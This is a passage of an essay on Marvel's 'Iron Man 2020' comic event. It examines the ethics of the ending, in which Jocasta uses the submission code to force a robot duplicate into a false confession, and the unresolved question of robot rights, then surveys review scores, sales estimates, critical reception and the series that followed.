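Jocasta uploads the submission code to Bain's duplicate during the fight in issue 5. According to Fandom, Jocasta then has the duplicate "expose herself" at a congressional hearing in issue 6. According to a fuller plot summary, the code forces the duplicate to take the blame for the uprising and say she tricked Tony into believing he was an artificial intelligence.

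If that summary is accurate, much of the confession is false. Tony directed the A.I. Army, while the duplicate fought against it. According to Marvel's recap, Tony had convinced himself that he was not the real Tony. The confession clears him of leading the uprising and presents it as a corporate plot, although the robots had joined because humans owned, restrained and destroyed them.

A story about freeing machines ends with one machine forcing another to obey. The best defense of this ending is that having rights does not protect anyone from being stopped. Human societies restrain and imprison dangerous people, and the duplicate is dangerous because she has killed the real Bain and is helping Arno enslave everyone else. Jocasta is also unlikely to be using the code out of contempt for machines, since she was its first victim in the story. On this view, treating the duplicate as a criminal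 is a way of treating her as a person.

The reply justifies using the code to disarm an enemy in the fight, but not using it at the hearing. By then the duplicate is no longer a threat, and a court that regarded her as a person would throw out a confession that someone else had written into her mind. If she is only a machine, the testimony is Jocasta's, delivered through a device. Jocasta is the character best placed to raise this objection, because she was once Stark Unlimited's ethicist and knows from experience what the code does, but the summaries record no scene in which she raises it.

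They also record no new law, court ruling or official promise that gives any robot a legal right. Tony's testimony in issue 15 had shown Congress how uncertain the law was, and the second hearing doesn't settle it. The robots do gain a kinder employer. Bhang, who repaired Jocasta and stood up for Shapiro, takes over the headquarters, which Tony renames Bhang Robotics. This improves the lives of the machines who work there, but their treatment still depends on who owns the company, as it did under Tony.

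Marvel's *7 Major Takeaways from 'Iron Man' #1* (2020), about the series that followed in September, describes Tony selling his shares in the company for $65 billion, moving to New York and backing away from technology to try to rediscover himself. The seven takeaways don't include the legal status of robots, though Tony's new armour has an onboard artificial intelligence called B.O.S.S., which still has some faults to fix.

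## How readers and critics received it

### Scores and sales

Critics gave *Iron Man 2020* middling marks. The review aggregator Comic Book Roundup gives the first issue an average of 6.7 out of 10 from fifteen critic reviews (*Iron Man 2020 #1*, 2020), the second 6.9 from only five (*Iron Man 2020 #2*, 2020), and the fourth 6.4 from four (*Iron Man 2020 #4*, 2020). Readers on the site were about as lukewarm, giving issue 1 an average of 7.2 and issues 2 and 4 an average of 6.8 each, with around twenty votes per issue. Wikipedia reports 6.4 from 36 reviews for the whole event.

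The fifteen scores for issue 1 range from 4.5 to 9.0 and come from thirteen websites, since Newsarama and Black Nerd Problems each ran two reviews. They are enough to show that opinion was divided but mildly favourable. The averages for later issues are much less reliable. Removing ComicBook.com's scores of 4.0 for issues 2 and 4 would raise each issue's average by more than 0.7 points.

The overall average score rose from issue 1 to issue 2 because several websites that gave the first issue low scores didn't score the second, and a website new to the series, Weird Science Marvel Comics, gave it 7.8. Among the four websites that scored both issues, the average fell from 7.25 to 6.7. Comics: The Gathering and ComicBook.com each scored the second issue two points lower, while Monkeys Fighting Robots and Henchman-4-Hire liked it better.

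Sales started well. Diamond Comic Distributors' *Diamond Announces Top Products for January 2020* (2020) ranks issue 1 ninth by dollars but outside the top ten by copies. Comichron's *January 2020 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops*, which estimates orders from Diamond's reports, ranks it thirteenth by copies, with 54,624 shipped to North American shops. Issue 1 ranked higher by dollars because it cost $4.99. An issue of *Amazing Spider-Man* that cost a dollar less ranked ninth by copies and thirteenth by dollars.

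Comichron's *February 2020 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops* estimates that shops ordered 29,128 copies of issue 2, down 47 percent from issue 1, which ranked it 57th that month. Such a drop was not unusual. Orders for Marvel's new *Thor* series had fallen by two thirds between its first and second issues that January. The tie-ins sold about half as well as the main series, with 14,916 copies of the first *2020 Force Works* and 13,260 of the first *2020 Machine Man*. Marvel also sold one-dollar reprints of old stories about the cast under the event's name, and shops ordered slightly more copies of Jocasta's reprint than of Arno's.

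Diamond released no monthly charts for June and July 2020, during the pandemic, so Comichron estimated relative orders from a sample of shops. Comichron's *June 2020 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops* puts issue 4 in 49th place, with 60 copies ordered for every 100 of *Justice League* #46. *July 2020 Comic Book Sales to Comics Shops* puts issue 5 in 63rd place, with 80 copies ordered for every 100 of *Avengers* #34. *Justice League* #49 is at 125 on the same scale, so shops ordered about 64 copies of issue 5 for every 100 of *Justice League*.

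Orders therefore seem to have held steady after the shutdown, although Comichron does not know what share of all shops its sample covers. The first issue of *2020 iWolverine* was slightly ahead of issue 5, at 82, a gap too small to mean much. All these figures count copies that shops ordered, some of which may not have sold.

### Whether the comic took robot rights seriously

The two highest scores for issue 1 came from reviewers who liked how it handled robot rights. David Brooke of AIPT, who gave it 8.5, had been persuaded by the case for robot rights in Slott's earlier series. He saw the event as that series' mirror image. Robots are now in danger in places where they used to work with humans, and readers who remember them working together feel the loss.

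That account and Brooke's comparison with the X-Men both explain well why the robots are sympathetic, but the comparison is less helpful on whether the robots are persons. The X-Men are humans with unusual genes, so readers don't need to be persuaded that they have minds. Bain's argument is that robots are a different case.

Charles Martin of Comics: The Gathering gave the issue 9.0, the highest score of any review. Martin had found the rights theme in the earlier series "simplistic and unsatisfying", describing it as a fashionable cause loosely attached to a plot full of explosions. Martin thought the event handled the theme better because it now drove the action, though the ideas were still simple.

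Martin also predicted that, since every main character is partly wrong, the two sides would have to fight, then form an alliance against the Entity and learn from each other. Martin thought the result could be very impressive if the characters grew in this way. The alliance forms in issue 6, but only inside the simulation that Tony uses to contain Arno, who never learns that he was wrong.

Among the tie-ins, *2020 Iron Age* won the clearest praise for its treatment of the conflict. Comic Book Roundup's *2020 Iron Age #1* (2020) quotes Matthew Blair of Multiversity Comics, who scored it 8.5 and called it a "pretty nuanced look into both sides" of the war. The other three critics gave it between 6.0 and 6.5. One of them, at the website GWW, thought the story about Alkhema's raid on the laboratory had a decent plot but a "holier than thou" tone, probably on purpose. Blair's description fits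 that story well because it is the one place where a freed robot must choose between two robot causes.

Pierce Lydon of Newsarama gave issue 1 of the main series a 6.0 in a review quoted by Comic Book Roundup. Lydon called it a book for diehards and doubted that it added much to familiar robot-rebellion stories. That criticism is fair about the outline of the plot, in which machines rise up, humans crack down and a greater menace approaches. Lydon did expect the series to become more effective once it had introduced everyone. Alexander Jones of Multiversity Comics was harsher, scoring the issue 5.0 and calling it boring and "emotionally distant". Emotional distance is a more damaging fault than a familiar plot here because the story depends on readers caring about machines.

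Several reviewers found both sides morally flawed but disagreed about whether this hurt the story. MEAWW's reviewer saw no real heroes on either side but still had a great deal of fun. Brooke considered the lack of anyone likable the issue's main drawback, because Arno is a villain who does not know it and Machine Man has a just cause but hates humanity. Martin thought the guilt on both sides was a strength. One reader on Comic Book Roundup enjoyed the conflict between humans and machines but felt that the human villains were needlessly evil. That objection has some force, since such villains make the debate rather uneven.

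Other critics blamed the jokes. ComicBook.com's *Iron Man 2020 #1 Review* (2020), by Jenna Anderson, argues that the comic wavers between a serious story about sentience and an adventure full of wisecracks. Nearly every big revelation comes with a quip, so the threat of a robot apocalypse starts to feel like filler between gags and fights. In Laughing Place's *Comic Review*, the reviewer liked the first issue and the name of the robots' bar, the Uncanny Valley, but grew tired of hearing robots call people "meatbags" and hoped that later issues would take the revolution more seriously.

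AIPT's *‘Iron Man 2020: Robot Revolution’ review* (2020), which covers the book that collects all six issues, found that the event did not take robot rights seriously enough. According to the review, Marvel had more or less advertised a story about robot rights, but they are not its main focus. The first issue contains flashes of deeper discussion, which soon give way to jokes about an animatronic figure from a pizza restaurant. Machine Man, supposedly the driving force of the rebellion, ends up as a lackey. The reviewer still had a good time and thought the story worked as a self-contained adventure.

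AIPT's later review deserves more weight than the early ones. Lydon, Jones, Brooke and Martin were judging only the first issue, before Arno invents the submission code, which leads to the comic's most serious scenes about what control does to a mind. AIPT's later reviewer had read those scenes and still found that the comic "flirts with bigger ideas" and then trades them for humour.

M.R. Jafri of Comic Crusaders criticized issue 3 for giving familiar robots such as H.E.R.B.I.E. only cameos and never showing what distinguishes one robot from another. Jafri wanted to see individual robots fighting in the streets and suspected that Marvel was saving such scenes for the tie-ins. Jafri also saw a topical theme that other reviewers passed over, the threat of a large company taking people's electronic identities and data.

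The construction worker thinks robots are replaceable. The best argument for robot rights against his view would be a robot who couldn't be replaced by another, and the many cameos don't provide one. Jocasta and Machine Man do, but Machine Man's best scenes are in his own tie-in, and AIPT noted that the collected edition barely refers to the tie-ins.

The Slings and Arrows' *Iron Man 2020*, a review of the same collection, was more favorable about the large cast. It praised the story as a reminder of how many artificial intelligences Marvel has created, said the writers handled them well, and singled out H.E.R.B.I.E. as a special delight. Readers were also divided. One on Comic Book Roundup complained of shallow characters and "facile 'hot takes' on big ideas", while another said they were there only for the robot revolution.

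### The art and the ending

Nearly all the critics praised Woods's art. Jeremy Thomas of 411Mania gave issue 1 its lowest score, 4.5, but praised the art, character designs and colouring, which he thought had a sense of fun that the writing lacked. Jafri scored the art of issue 3 at four out of five and the writing at three. The Slings and Arrows had found Slott's earlier *Iron Man* issues full of good ideas badly carried out, and gave Woods most of the credit for the improvement. Woods draws machinery in detail, down to the cogs and ratchets, and still fills his panels with people.

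Martin admired the colours in the scene where Arno confronts Machine Man. Street lamps, rain, electronics and a glowing bomb tint the page without obscuring the drawing. Brooke liked the curved panels that make a montage of news broadcasts look like screens floating in space.

A few reviewers were less impressed by the art. Oz Longworth of Black Nerd Problems listed it among the things that made issue 1 forgettable, although a colleague there had praised it a week earlier. Jafri thought the drawing was weaker when the Starks just stand and talk. AIPT's review of the collection found the first issue or two slightly off, but decided once the fighting started that Woods was born to draw battles between armoured suits. One reader could not get over how stupid Arno's shoulder gears looked, but MEAWW praised Woods for making them look cool.

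Reviewers disagreed about the scene in issue 4 where Tony, whose mind has been copied, accepts that he has been himself all along. Tucker, writing for the website But Why Tho?, gave the issue 8.0 and counted its last pages among the best character moments of the year. Chase Magnett of ComicBook.com gave it 4.0 and thought Iron Man needed livelier stories before readers could be expected to care whether he is alive or dead.

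Opinions of the ending differed just as much. Tucker had enjoyed most of the event and found the last battle exciting, but the resolution didn't move him. He thought the many guest heroes didn't matter in the end, and he wanted an epilogue for Arno. He gave the issue 3.5 out of 5. Anthony Wendel, in Monkeys Fighting Robots' *IRON MAN 2020 #6 Brings It All Together*, predicted that fans would either love or hate an ending that depends on a plot device. He was content with it, partly because the writers had made Arno so close to a supervillain that there was little more Arno could have done with the armour.

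The Slings and Arrows called the cure for Tony's artificial condition "rather a cheap ending" but praised how Slott and Gage set up and resolve the threat to the Earth. AIPT, reviewing the collection, similarly thought that the moment when Tony gets his body back falls flat, but it called the finale "truly satisfying" and said it lets everyone come out looking good.

All four reviewers judge the ending as the close of an adventure. None mentions that Jocasta uses the submission code to extract a confession, or asks whether the robots have won any rights. The reviewers may have been avoiding spoilers, as Tucker says he was about the final twist, but The Slings and Arrows and AIPT were reviewing a finished book and could have raised the subject without giving away the details. It seems more likely that the fight with the Entity had so overshadowed the rights question by the last issue that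 the reviewers did not notice it was missing.

AIPT's reviewer also thought that, because of the pandemic delays, the series had lost momentum and gone unnoticed next to Marvel's larger events of that year, *Empyre* and *X of Swords*.

### The series that followed

Three weeks after the finale, on 16 September 2020, Marvel launched a new *Iron Man* series by Christopher Cantwell, who had written one of the stories in *2020 Iron Age*, and the artist Cafu. Critics liked it much better than the event. Comic Book Roundup's *Iron Man #1* (2020) gives the first issue 7.8 from 21 reviews and an average of 8.3 from 65 readers. Multiversity Comics gave the event's first issue 5.0 and Cantwell's 8.7, though the reviewers were different. Martin rated Cantwell's first issue lower than the event's, at 8.0 compared with 9.0.

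Jenna Anderson's reviews changed most sharply. In ComicBook.com's *Iron Man #1 Review* (2020), she dismisses the event as "bloated and essentially-inconsequential" and welcomes a comic that clears away much of Tony's recent history. She gave *Iron Man #1* a 10, after giving the first two issues of *Iron Man 2020* a 6.0 and a 4.0. In the new comic, Tony tries to find out who he is without his fame and meets Patsy Walker, the hero Hellcat, who sees through his public image. He remarks that people need to remember what it is like to be human, and Anderson concludes that Marvel has finally remembered this about Tony.

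Oscar Maltby of Newsarama made a similar point in GamesRadar+'s *Best Shots review*, where he welcomed a "grounded take" on the character and said Tony had recently felt more machine than man. He was commenting on characterisation, not robot rights, but he used "machine" to mean someone with little inner life. Slott and Gage had set out to show that machines do have inner lives.

The new series also ends Tony's romance with Janet Van Dyne, who had insisted during the event that people stop calling him an "it". Major Spoilers found the breakup brutal. Theo Dwyer of Bleeding Cool gave the issue 2.0, the lowest score from any critic, and questioned whether the comic explains why Tony is having a midlife crisis. The event could have provided a reason, since he had just spent months believing he was a copy of a dead man.
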